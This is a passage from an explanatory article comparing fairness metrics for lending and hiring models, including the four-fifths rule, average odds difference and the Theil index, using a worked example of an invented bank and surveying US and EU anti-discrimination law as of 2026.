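A court reviews decisions that an employer has already made, whereas a developer who uses the four-fifths rule while building a model looks for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.8. Raghavan and Kim report that hiring-software firms often test a model for gaps in selection rates, remove the data that contribute to those gaps, and rebuild the model until it passes.

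A model can pass the 80 per cent rule and still predict poorly. One that selects people at random passes any test of statistical parity, apart from chance variation. Among the bank's models, Model 3 fails the rule and Model 5 passes. Yet Model 3 classifies 80 per cent of applicants correctly in both groups, while Model 5 classifies 80 per cent of privileged applicants correctly but only 60 per cent of unprivileged ones. Half of the unprivileged applicants Model 5 approves will not repay their loans.

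Passing also depends on the test data. A model that passes with applicants from New York may fail with applicants from Atlanta. A firm that wants a better result can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to its test data, or use a dataset so small that no gap is statistically significant. Neither changes how the model treats real applicants. Many hiring models produce scores, so the firm can also choose a cutoff at which the groups' selection rates match, even if one group ranks well below the other among those selected. The difference in rank matters if interviewers see the rankings later.

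Raghavan and Kim would keep comparisons of selection rates in audits, but add three checks:

- Predictive validity is how accurate the model is overall.
- Differential validity is whether it is equally accurate for each group, which Model 5 is not.
- Subgroup calibration is whether people with the same score have the same outcomes on average, whichever group they belong to.

All three need true labels. Developers have these in their training data, but not for the applicants whom a deployed model rejects, so the best time for these checks is before deployment. Past discrimination can bias the labels, so Raghavan and Kim also want firms to document where their labels come from. They argue that passing an audit should not protect a firm from later lawsuits, because that protection would give firms a reason to manipulate the audit.

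### The case for a crude threshold

One argument for the four-fifths rule is that it requires only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. A journalist or trade union with those counts can therefore check whether a firm meets it without seeing the model or knowing who would have done well in the job. A common threshold also stops each firm from choosing its own standard after seeing its results.

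Raghavan and Kim accept some of this. Biased labels don't affect comparisons of selection rates, and these comparisons encourage firms to look for models that are equally accurate but have smaller gaps. Such models often exist. The bank, for example, could replace Model 1 with Model 3 without losing accuracy.

These are good arguments for using the threshold as a warning. If the warning is false, the main consequence is an investigation, and the employer can explain the gap. They are much weaker arguments for treating a pass as proof of fairness, because a firm that knows the threshold can adjust its data or cutoff to meet it. Outsiders also need the counts to check the result, but American employers generally do not have to publish selection rates. In July 2026, the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop collecting even its standard reports on workforce demographics.

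### American law in late 2026

The federal government is now trying to abandon the disparate impact doctrine itself. Executive Order 14281, of 23 April 2025, directed agencies to remove it from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to the National Consumer Law Center. The order, as quoted by the Justice Department, objects that the doctrine creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. Legally, this is wrong, because a disparity only starts a case and the employer can still justify the practice. But defending a case is expensive, and Raghavan and Kim agree that employers shape their practices to avoid one.

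Several agencies have acted on the order. In December 2025 the Justice Department ended disparate impact liability under its rules for federally funded programmes, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers*. The Education Department dropped its own rule for schools in July 2026, as ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports.

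For hiring, the main development was an opinion of 9 June 2026 from the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), the part of the Justice Department that advises the executive branch on law. The Office concluded that the EEOC's reading of Title VII, including the Uniform Guidelines, is unconstitutional. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice is reasonable or useful, while a worker must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. Former EEOC leaders replied that the Supreme Court has applied the disparate impact provisions for years without finding them unconstitutional. According to Husch Blackwell, a law firm, they also criticised the opinion's reliance on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Burrows (2026), a former EEOC chair, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in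 the Digital Age* that disparate impact doctrine is right to test whether hiring software measures what the job requires.

The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) says that the opinion did not change Title VII and that workers can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII and state law. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, removed references to the Guidelines from its hiring regulations in July 2026. The EEOC planned to rescind its part of the Guidelines in November, effective January 2027, although the National Law Review notes that the rescission would not bind the other agencies. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

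Rescinding the Guidelines would remove the official source of the 0.8 threshold, but the three steps of a case would remain in the statute. The Guidelines could not set a legal test anyway, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, records and reports.

Lenders have seen a more immediate change. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the "effects test", its version of the disparate impact doctrine, from its main fair-lending regulation, effective 21 July 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations have sued, and the written arguments are expected to continue until January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. For now, the invented bank could use Model 1 without facing an effects test under that regulation, though it might still face one under state law. California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict anti-discrimination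 rules for lenders, according to American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot*.

### Which metric does each law ask for?

| Law or rule | Applies to | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII | US employers | None fixed; courts usually look for a statistically significant gap in selection rates |
| Uniform Guidelines | US employers, as a guide for agencies | Disparate impact ratio, threshold 0.8, compared with the group with the highest rate |
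| Federal fair-lending regulation since July 2026 | US lenders | None |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Employers using automated hiring tools | Disparate impact ratio for each group, no threshold |
| Illinois Human Rights Act | Employers using AI in hiring and other job decisions | None fixed |
| EU equality directives | Employers and many service providers | None fixed |

New York City kept the ratio from the four-fifths rule but dropped the threshold. Employers that use an automated hiring tool must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. The ratio is the group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. No ratio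 counts as a pass or a fail, and completing an audit does not protect the employer from a discrimination claim.

By contrast, an Illinois amendment that took effect in January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups, but does not prescribe a statistic for measuring that effect.

The European Union's closest equivalent to the disparate impact doctrine is indirect discrimination. A neutral rule is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a "particular disadvantage", unless it has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Claimants can use statistics, but the law sets no numerical threshold. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that protected workers against unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women qualified,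 a ratio of 0.89. The court thought this gap did not look large enough, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time, which a single audit of a model couldn't show.

None of these laws requires the average odds difference or the Theil index. None names the statistical parity difference either, but the usual significance tests in American courts check whether that difference could be due to chance. The statistical parity difference may therefore matter more in a disparate impact case than the ratio named after the doctrine. True labels are relevant only when the employer has to justify the practice. The employer then has to show that its test predicts performance, but not that the test's errors fall equally on both groups.

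## What does average odds difference add, and what can it hide?

The disparate impact ratio and the statistical parity difference don't account for whether applicants would repay. The average odds difference compares applicants with the same true label, so it can detect a model whose mistakes favour one group. But it averages two gaps into one number and depends on the labels being correct.

### Comparing people with the same true label

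*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed equalized odds as an alternative to statistical parity. It requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. A model that satisfies equalized odds, like the bank's Model 3, can still approve the groups at different rates, but only because a different share of each group would repay.

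Equalized odds also changes who is harmed by poor predictions. Without it, a lender that knows little about a small group may profit most by rejecting most of its members, including many who would repay. Under equalized odds, the lender can be no more accurate for the group it understands best than for the one it understands least, so it has a reason to collect better data on the latter.

Hardt and colleagues tested several lending rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. With one cutoff for everyone, among people who would not default, black people were much less likely to qualify for a loan than white or Asian people. Giving every racial group the same approval rate reversed this gap. Equalized odds removed it by design, but people of every race who would not default were slightly less likely to get a loan than under a rule that equalised only true positive rates.

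### Why equal odds and equal selection rates conflict

Under equalized odds, the statistical parity difference equals the gap in base rates multiplied by the difference between the true positive rate and the false positive rate. For Model 3, this is −0.12.

That product grows as the model improves. If Model 3 approved 90% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not, the statistical parity difference would widen to −0.16, and for a perfect model it would be −0.20. So when base rates differ, a bank that maintains equalized odds moves further from statistical parity as its predictions get better.

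Most models don't satisfy equalized odds exactly. For these, Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, split the statistical parity difference into three parts:

statistical parity difference = base rate u × gap in true positive rates + (1 − base rate u) × gap in false positive rates + gap in base rates × (true positive rate p − false positive rate p)

All gaps are unprivileged minus privileged. The bank's models divide up as follows.

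| Model | Part from true positive rates | Part from false positive rates | Part from base rates | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.033 | −0.050 | −0.117 | −0.20 |
| 2 | +0.040 | +0.085 | −0.125 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.120 | −0.12 |
| 4 | −0.030 | −0.110 | −0.080 | −0.22 |
| 5 | −0.080 | +0.120 | −0.120 | −0.08 |

Model 2 reaches parity by offsetting the difference in base rates. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 85% of the unprivileged group and 75% of the privileged group. Among applicants who would not repay, it approves 27% of the unprivileged group and 12.5% of the privileged group. Its average odds difference, the mean of those two gaps, is +0.121, compared with −0.083 for Model 1.

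The table also separates Models 1 and 4, which look similar on statistical parity difference. More than half of Model 1's gap comes from base rates. Under Model 4, nearly two thirds comes from treating people with the same true label differently. (The split depends on which group serves as the reference. With the roles swapped, Model 4's share is just over half.)

If both base rates were 50%, the third part would vanish, the other two would have equal weights, and the average odds difference would equal the statistical parity difference for every model. So the average odds difference adds most when base rates are far apart or far from 50%.

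Rivas and Frank found a reversal like Model 2's on the Adult dataset. They trained models to withstand small manipulations of the input data, with and without a limit on the gap between men's and women's average scores. Without the limit, a small neural network predicted a high income more often for men than for women, by 18.3 percentage points, and recognised high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8.7 points. A moderate limit narrowed the gap in selection rates to 10.0 points, still in men's favour, but reversed the gap in true positive rates to 8.7 points in women's favour. These figures are averages of three runs that varied by about five points. A simpler model showed a reversal of 3.0 points, which was smaller than its variation between runs.

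A lender that insists on statistical parity still has to decide which errors to change. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* gives the example of an invented mortgage lender, where 33% of older applicants and 10% of younger applicants would repay. The lender can reach parity by approving 70% of the people who would repay in both age groups, but it then approves 26% of the younger people who would not repay, compared with 10% of the older ones. It can also reach parity by approving 30% of the people who would not repay in both age groups, but it then approves only 45% of the older people who would repay, compared with 80% of the younger ones. Statistical parity difference is 0 in both cases, while average odds difference is about +0.08 in the first and +0.175 in the second.

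In the paper, researchers at the Dutch justice ministry's research centre raise a practical concern about relying on parity checks. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights recommends such a check when organisations use profiling to select people for investigation, but does not explicitly mention error rates. A parity check can pass a model that wrongly flags one group far more often, and fail a model whose error rates are equal.

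### When the two gaps cancel

Bellamy and colleagues' definitions for AIF360 state that an average odds difference of 0 implies equal benefit for both groups. Model 5 is a counterexample. Its gaps of −0.20 and +0.20 cancel to give a score of 0, but it approves only 60% of the unprivileged applicants who would repay, compared with 80% of the privileged ones. It also passes the 80 per cent rule.

All three group metrics can be perfect even when a model is wrong about 80% of unprivileged applicants. Suppose the bank kept Model 5's decisions for the privileged group, but approved only 8 of the 40 unprivileged applicants who would repay and 48 of the 60 who would not. It would approve 56 people in each group, so the ratio would be 1 and the statistical parity difference 0. The gaps in true and false positive rates would be −0.60 and +0.60, so the average odds difference would also be 0.

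The two gaps typically have opposite signs when a model predicts less well for one group, so that it misses more of the people in that group who would repay and approves more of those who would not. If the model is simply more lenient towards one group, that group has higher true positive and false positive rates, and the gaps have the same sign. The average odds difference is half the sum of the two gaps, so gaps with opposite signs offset each other. Subtracting the false positive gap from the true positive gap and halving the result gives the difference in balanced accuracy between the groups, which for Model 5 is 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20. The average odds difference therefore measures unequal leniency, and a model can have a perfect score of 0 however much its balanced accuracy differs between groups.

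The average absolute odds difference covers both problems. It equals the size of the average odds difference or the size of the gap in balanced accuracy, whichever is larger. For Model 5 it is 0.20. But it no longer shows which group does better. Model 2 scores 0.121 and Model 4 scores 0.129, although Model 2 favours unprivileged applicants and Model 4 favours privileged ones.

The survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) describes one metric that takes the larger of the two absolute gaps, which would be 0.142 for Model 2, and other work that keeps the sign of the true positive gap to show the direction of the imbalance. Some toolkits use different formulas under similar names, which is one more reason to publish the two signed gaps themselves. Readers can calculate all of these versions from the two gaps, which take up hardly more space than their average.

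### Two errors with different victims

Even when the two gaps have the same sign, average odds difference gives them equal weight, although they affect different people. A gap in true positive rates affects applicants who would repay and need the loan. A gap in false positive rates affects applicants who would default, and lending to them loses the bank money and may leave them worse off too.

The weights can change the ranking of the bank's models. Model 4 has a worse average odds difference (−0.129) than Model 1 (−0.083), but most of Model 4's score comes from false positives. It lends to 60% of the privileged applicants who would not repay and to 42% of the unprivileged ones. It is debatable whether getting such a loan is a privilege. Equal opportunity difference leaves these applicants out, and on that metric Model 4 is slightly better than Model 1 (−0.075 compared with −0.083).

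The average odds difference also gives equal weight to rates rather than to people. Model 5 turns away 8 more unprivileged applicants who would have repaid, and lends to 12 more who will not, than it would at the privileged group's rates. These differences cancel out in the average odds difference, but the extra loans do not help the 8 people turned away.

Hardt and colleagues considered a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default, so a loan to someone who defaults costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay. An applicant would weigh these errors differently, and in criminal justice the views of society and the individual are further apart. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) cites estimates that rating a future reoffender as low risk costs between 2.6 and more than 15 times as much as rating a non-reoffender as high risk.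 Those are costs to society, but a defendant wrongly rated as high risk bears the consequences personally.

Chouldechova illustrates this with a simple sentencing policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference between two groups' average sentences is the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences multiplied by the difference between the groups' false positive rates. If the maximum is five years longer than the minimum and the false positive rates differ by 20 percentage points, non-reoffenders in the group with the higher rate serve an extra year on average. The average odds difference could still be 0 if the tool rated that group's reoffenders as high risk less often than the other group's, but its non-reoffenders would still serve the extra year.

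The average odds difference can also be a poor measure of the harm an auditor is concerned about. *Access Denied* (2025), a paper on what data auditors need, uses it to audit predictions of who has public health coverage. The paper justifies this choice on the grounds that false positives are harmful, because people wrongly predicted to have coverage may miss out on support, while true positives are neutral. If so, the gap in false positive rates alone would measure the relevant harm. The average also includes the gap in true positive rates, so it could differ from 0 even if both groups had the same false positive rate.

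### When the labels are wrong

So far, we have assumed that the labels record who actually repaid. Suppose instead that the bank has no repayment records and uses its former loan officers' decisions as labels. The officers approved all 60 privileged applicants who would repay, but only 30 of the 40 unprivileged ones. A model that copies their decisions has a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 0% in both groups, so its average odds difference is 0. Measured against actual repayment, the difference would be −0.125, because the model rejects 10 unprivileged applicants who would have repaid.

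The biased labels can also make an accurate model look biased. If another model approved exactly the people who would repay, its 10 extra approvals would count as false positives under the officers' labels. Its average odds difference would be +0.071, which suggests that it favours the unprivileged group. A developer who reduced this to 0 by rejecting those 10 people would restore the officers' bias.

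Labels that record new arrests, like those in COMPAS, miss many crimes. Chouldechova notes that in 2015 American police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may in fact have reoffended. If the police catch a larger share of one group's offenders, comparisons of the groups' error rates can be misleading.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels give an idea of the size of the problem. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), changing a growing share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative widened the gap in true positive rates, and the effect was considerably larger than that of having too little data on the group. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) shows that a measurement can even move in the wrong direction. It tests models that mark which pixels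 of an image belong to an object, and its metric is the gap between groups in how well the marked area matches the label. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the gap measured against the corrupted labels from 11.4% to 10.0%, while the gap against clean labels grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. Average odds difference has the same weakness because it also compares predictions with recorded labels.

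One response is to go back to metrics that need no labels. The model that copies the loan officers has a statistical parity difference of −0.30 and a disparate impact ratio of 0.50, so both metrics show a large gap where the average odds difference shows none. But the bank can't use them to work out how much of the gap comes from the officers and how much from real differences in repayment. Ignoring real differences can also do harm. If 10% of one group and 2% of another have a disease, a test that flags 6% of each must miss at least 4 sick people per 100 in the first group and wrongly flag at least 4 healthy people per 100 in the second. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) argue that statistical parity is often neither feasible nor desirable in tasks like this.

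The meaning of an average odds difference therefore depends largely on how the label was produced. A missed repayment is fairly objective, but a manager's past hiring decision may contain the bias that an audit is looking for. When the label is suspect, an average odds difference of zero shows only that the model agrees with the records equally well for both groups.

Even with accurate labels, a metric calculated only from groups, scores and outcomes cannot always show how the scores were produced. Hardt and colleagues describe two lenders. One starts with individual evidence about each applicant and then adjusts the score for group membership, because the groups repay at different rates. The other uses only wealth, which fully determines the chance of repayment and happens to differ between the groups. Many people would object more to the first lender, but the numbers can be chosen so that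 groups, scores and repayments have exactly the same distribution in both cases, and then no such metric can distinguish the lenders. Both violate equalized odds, and the second lender would have to start adjusting its scores by group to satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as grounds for further investigation and not as proof of unfairness.

### What the impossibility theorems say

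Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that a lender can't observe its true positive rate if it lends only to people it expects to repay, but it can observe what share of its borrowers repay. This share is the positive predictive value, and a model satisfies predictive parity when it is the same in both groups. Model 3 doesn't satisfy predictive parity, because 86% of its privileged borrowers repay, compared with 73% of its unprivileged ones.

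This measure was at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica objected that the tool's errors fell more heavily on black defendants, and its developer replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both could be right, using an equation that follows from the definitions:

false positive rate = base rate / (1 − base rate) × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × true positive rate

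Suppose 80% of the bank's borrowers in each group repay, and it approves 80% of the people who would repay in each group. With base rates of 60% and 40%, the equation gives false positive rates of 30% and 13%. If base rates differ, a model with predictive parity therefore cannot have equal true and false positive rates, unless it produces no false positives or approves nobody who would repay. In the COMPAS data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. Equalising the rate at which the tool wrongly rated people as high risk, while keeping predictive parity, would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who reoffended. Chouldechova suggests that giving up some predictive parity may be better.

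Kleinberg and colleagues proved similarly that risk scores can meet three conditions at once only if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. The first condition is that the scores are calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 repay. The second is that people who would repay have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same for people who would not.

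The bank's figures show why. Let y be the average score of applicants who would repay and x the average score of those who would not. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who would repay, so

privileged group: 40x + 60y = 60

unprivileged group: 60x + 40y = 40

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The paper also proves an approximate version, so the conflict remains when the conditions hold only roughly.

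Bellamy and colleagues cite this theorem for the claim that no model can satisfy every definition of fairness. But both theorems describe a conflict between error rates and what a score or an approval means, and none of the four metrics compared here measures that meaning. Statistical parity difference and average odds difference disagree because of the simpler arithmetic of selection rates, which doesn't depend on calibration, so the theorems don't explain their disagreement.

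The theorems also apply to equalized odds, not to an average odds difference of 0. For example, a model might approve 33 privileged applicants who would repay and 11 who would not, compared with 27 and 9 in the unprivileged group. It satisfies predictive parity because 75% of approved applicants in each group would repay. Its gaps are +0.125 in true positive rates and −0.125 in false positive rates, so its average odds difference is 0, even though the base rates differ and the model misclassifies 30% of applicants. Whenever base rates differ and an imperfect model that makes false positives has both predictive parity and an average odds difference of 0, its two gaps are nonzero and cancel.

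## What does the Theil index measure, and why does it move against the group metrics?

The average odds difference can be 0 for a model that makes many mistakes, if they balance out between the groups. The Theil index depends on the number and kind of mistakes a model makes, regardless of group. Narrowing a gap between groups therefore does not by itself improve the index, and can make it worse.

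### From incomes to benefits

The economist Henri Theil introduced the index in 1967 to measure income inequality. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026) gives a value of 0.31 for the United States, which is also the median for 210 economies. About nine in ten of those economies have values between 0.13 and 0.66.

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018) brought this family of measures into machine learning in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*. They objected that most definitions of fairness are conditions that a model either meets or fails, so these definitions can't be used to determine which of two unfair models is worse. Economists had long studied the same problem with incomes, so the paper treats a model's decisions as a distribution of benefits and measures how unequal that distribution is.

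The usual benefit score of 0, 1 or 2 comes from the same paper. Speicher and colleagues take the true label as what a person deserves, so the score shows whether an applicant gets less than that, exactly that or more. (Biased labels distort this as much as they distort the average odds difference.) They then look for an inequality measure with five properties:

- Anonymity: only the benefits count, not who has them.
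- Population invariance: copying every applicant ten times leaves the result unchanged, so analysts can compare a small bank with a large one.
- The transfer principle: moving benefit from someone with more to someone with less, without reversing their order, reduces inequality.
- Zero-normalization: the measure is 0 when everyone has the same benefit.
- Decomposability: for any division into groups, the total is the sum of a part between the groups and a part within them.

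The Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, lacks the last property. The generalized entropy indices have all five, and they are also scale-invariant, meaning that doubling every benefit changes nothing. For any alpha other than 0 and 1, the formula is

generalized entropy index = 1 / (n × alpha × (alpha − 1)) × Σ [(b/μ)^alpha − 1]

where b is a person's benefit, μ is the average benefit and n is the number of people. As alpha approaches 1, this becomes the Theil index.

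The bank example illustrates the transfer principle. Suppose one of Model 1's loans went to an applicant who would repay instead of one who would default. The defaulter's benefit would fall from 2 to 1, the repayer's would rise from 0 to 1, and the Theil index would fall from 0.139 to 0.132.

Model 1's Theil index of 0.139 is its error rate, 0.2, multiplied by ln 2. This relationship holds whenever a model makes equal numbers of false positives and false negatives, because the average benefit is then 1. Models 1, 2 and 3 all meet this condition, so their index reflects only their accuracy. Model 3 makes the same number of each kind of mistake as Model 1 but spreads them differently across the groups, and its index is the same. Model 2 makes one more mistake of each kind, so its index is slightly higher, even though it is the only one of the three with equal selection rates.

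### Why lenient lenders score well

Model 4 is less accurate than Model 1, yet its Theil index is half as large. It makes 49 false positives and only 3 false negatives, and the two kinds of mistake have very different effects. With benefits of 0, 1 and 2, the index depends only on the shares of all applicants who are false positives and false negatives:

μ = 1 + share of false positives − share of false negatives

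Theil index = 2 × ln 2 × share of false positives / μ − ln μ

For Model 4, μ is 1.23 and the index is 0.340 / 1.23 − 0.207 = 0.069.

Starting from Model 1, one more false positive raises the index by 0.0012, and one more false negative raises it by 0.0057, nearly five times as much. An extra loan therefore lowers the index, on average, if the applicant has more than about an 18% chance of repaying, whereas the lender that Hardt and colleagues considered needed an 82% chance.

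If the bank approves everyone, half the applicants have a benefit of 1 and half have 2, and the Theil index is 0.057. If it rejects everyone, half have 0 and half have 1, and the index is 0.693. Both policies are right about half the applicants, and both have a statistical parity difference and an average odds difference of 0. The Theil index differs because it measures inequality relative to the average benefit. The two halves are one unit apart under either policy, but that gap is relatively much larger when everyone is rejected, because the average benefit is then 0.5 instead of 1.5.

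A bank that never refuses anyone who would repay can't score above 0.060 on the Theil index, however many bad loans it makes. Beyond a certain point, more bad loans lower the index. If a bank that approves everyone instead correctly rejects one applicant who would default, its index rises slightly, from 0.0566 to 0.0569, because the average benefit falls and the gap between benefits of 1 and 2 becomes larger relative to that average.

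Speicher and colleagues prove that the most accurate model need not be the fairest on an index of this kind. Suppose that 100 applicants look identical to the bank and 40 of them would repay. The most accurate policy is to reject them all, which leaves 40 people with a benefit of 0 and 60 with a benefit of 1. Because the index is scale-invariant, we can double the benefits without changing it, so that the 60 have 2 each. If we then move one unit from 24 of them to 24 of the people with nothing, inequality falls by the transfer principle. This leaves 16 people with 0, 48 with 1 and 36 with 2, which is the distribution the bank would get on average by approving each applicant with a probability of 60%. This partly random policy lowers the Theil index from 0.511 to 0.234, although it also lowers accuracy from 60% to 48%. Approving all 100 would lower the index to 0.050.

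The loss of accuracy has no limit. In another of the paper's examples, with an alpha of 2, the fairest way to treat indistinguishable people is to approve them all, even if fewer than half have a positive label. If only 1 in 100 applicants would repay a loan, approving everyone is the fairest policy but is right about only 1 applicant in 100, while rejecting everyone is right about 99.

Better information can also raise the index. Suppose that 80 of 100 indistinguishable applicants would repay and the bank approves them all, which gives an accuracy of 80% and a Theil index of 0.049. The bank then gets information that distinguishes a group of 30 applicants, of whom only 14 would repay. Rejecting those 30 raises its accuracy to 82%, but the index more than triples, to 0.167.

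The same pattern appeared on real data. Speicher and colleagues trained three kinds of model on Adult and COMPAS, ranked people by score, and gradually moved the cut-off from approving everyone to rejecting everyone. Unfairness rose throughout, while accuracy rose and then fell. They measured unfairness with an alpha of 2, so their values are not Theil indices.

On COMPAS, where the favourable outcome is a prediction of not reoffending, the unfairness index of a logistic regression model peaked near 0.6. This peak reveals little about the model, because predicting that every defendant would reoffend gives about the same value. About 55% of the defendants did not reoffend, so the index for that prediction is ½ × 0.55 / 0.45 = 0.61. Predicting that nobody would reoffend gives about 0.06. The three models scored between 0.134 and 0.151 when tuned for accuracy, so by this measure all of them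 were less fair than predicting that nobody would reoffend.

This preference for leniency can be reasonable. Many applicants would think a wrongful refusal much worse than an undeserved loan, and many people would think wrongful detention much worse than undeserved release. But the numbers 0, 1 and 2 determine how strong the preference is, and they aren't based on evidence about how much each mistake harms people. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge that the right values depend on the context and may be hard to determine, and that these values could reflect the good of society instead of the individual's wishes.

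### How much of the inequality lies between groups?

Analysts can split the Theil index into a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index they would get if every applicant had the average benefit of their group:

between-group part = Σ (group's share of all benefit) × ln(group's average benefit / μ)

The rest is a weighted average of each group's own Theil index, with the same shares as weights. Jin, Gim and colleagues note in *A Fair Empirical Risk Minimization with Generalized Entropy* (2023) that these weights add up to 1 only when alpha is 0 or 1. The Theil index therefore has an advantage over the version with an alpha of 2, whose within-group part isn't a true average.

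A group's average benefit has a simple form:

average benefit = selection rate − base rate + 1

Under Model 2, the bank selects 50% of each group, while the base rates are 60% and 40%. The average benefit is therefore 0.90 in the privileged group and 1.10 in the unprivileged group. The groups receive 45% and 55% of the total benefit, so the between-group part is 0.45 × ln 0.90 + 0.55 × ln 1.10 = 0.005.

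| Model | Average benefit, privileged | Average benefit, unprivileged | Between-group part | Within-group part | Theil index | Statistical parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.139 | 0.139 | −0.20 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 0.0050 | 0.141 | 0.146 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.0008 | 0.138 | 0.139 | −0.12 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.00003 | 0.069 | 0.069 | −0.22 |
| 5 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 0.0017 | 0.196 | 0.198 | −0.08 |

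Even for Model 2, the between-group part is only about 3% of the total index. The rest comes from differences between people in the same group, so the total barely reflects differences between groups.

The between-group part also measures a different gap from the statistical parity difference. It is 0 when the gap in selection rates equals the gap in base rates. This happens under Model 1, which selects 60% of the privileged group and 40% of the unprivileged group, matching their base rates. By this standard, Model 1's 20-point gap is ideal, and equal selection rates favor the unprivileged group. The between-group part ranks the five models in the reverse of their order on statistical parity difference, except for Models 1 and 4.

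The between-group part also doesn't match the average odds difference, which is 0 for Models 3 and 5. Jin and colleagues show that equalized odds guarantees a between-group part of 0 if the base rates are equal. Model 3 satisfies equalized odds, but the base rates differ, so false positives make up 8% of the privileged group and 12% of the unprivileged group, while false negatives make up 12% and 8%, respectively. The unprivileged group therefore has a higher average benefit.

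The formulas can reproduce the familiar group comparisons if the analyst redefines the benefit. Speicher and colleagues list a suitable benefit for each common definition of group fairness. For statistical parity, everyone who gets the favourable outcome has a benefit of 1 and everyone else has 0, so a group's average benefit is its selection rate. The between-group part is then 0.020 for Model 1, 0.011 for Model 4 and 0 for Model 2. Generalized entropy is a relative measure, like the disparate impact ratio, so the between-group part also ranks Model 4 ahead of Model 1, although the statistical parity difference does not.

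This version also accounts for the size of the groups. In an example from the paper, two groups contain 70% and 30% of the people with negative labels. One model has false positive rates of 80% in the larger group and 60% in the smaller, and the other has these rates reversed. Both models have a gap of 20 points, but with an alpha of 2 the between-group inequality is 0.06 for the first model and 0.04 for the second.

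### When closing the gap between groups raises the total

Most mitigation methods try to reduce a gap between groups, but Speicher and colleagues prove that this can increase total inequality. They compare two models from all those that reach a required level of accuracy: the one with the lowest total inequality and the one with the lowest between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, the second model must have both a higher within-group part and a higher total.

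Suppose one model in the set has the lowest total Theil index and another has the lowest between-group part. Because the second model has a higher total, its within-group part must be larger than the first's, by more than the difference between their between-group parts. For example, all five of the bank's models reach an accuracy of 70%. Model 4 has the lowest total, and Model 1 has the lowest between-group part. Choosing Model 1 over Model 4 lowers the between-group part by 0.00003 and raises the within-group part by 0.070.

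This result follows almost directly from the definitions. It compares a group-optimal model with the model with the lowest possible total inequality, which few developers will have. It doesn't show that a mitigation method will worsen total inequality compared with the ordinary model a developer started from.

The paper examines this in an experiment, again with an alpha of 2, that limits the difference in false negative rates between white and non-white defendants in COMPAS. A false negative here is someone who did not reoffend but whom the model expected to. The researchers trained a series of logistic regression models, tightening the limit in 20 steps from no constraint to the strictest one. As the between-group part of inequality shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost continuously. Total inequality also rose from roughly the fourth step to the eighth, and for some settings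 it was higher than without any constraint.

The effect is real, but the evidence comes from one method on one dataset, and the total did not rise at every step. There was also little between-group inequality to reduce. For the logistic regression model, it never exceeded about 0.01 at any cut-off tested on COMPAS.

The size of the between-group part depends on how finely the analyst divides people. Splitting existing groups further can only increase it or leave it unchanged, and if every person is a separate group, it equals the total. When Speicher and colleagues combined sex, race and age into ever smaller groups on COMPAS, the between-group share grew with the number of groups. The share between men and women was much smaller for the random forest than for the other two models, although all three had about the same accuracy and total inequality.

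A small between-group share is therefore weak evidence that group differences don't matter. When there are two large groups and the benefit takes only three values, most of the variation will nearly always be within the groups. Discrimination can be serious even if it explains little of the variation between individuals, just as a pay gap between men and women can be serious in a country where most income inequality is among people of the same sex.

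### Other benefits and other values of alpha

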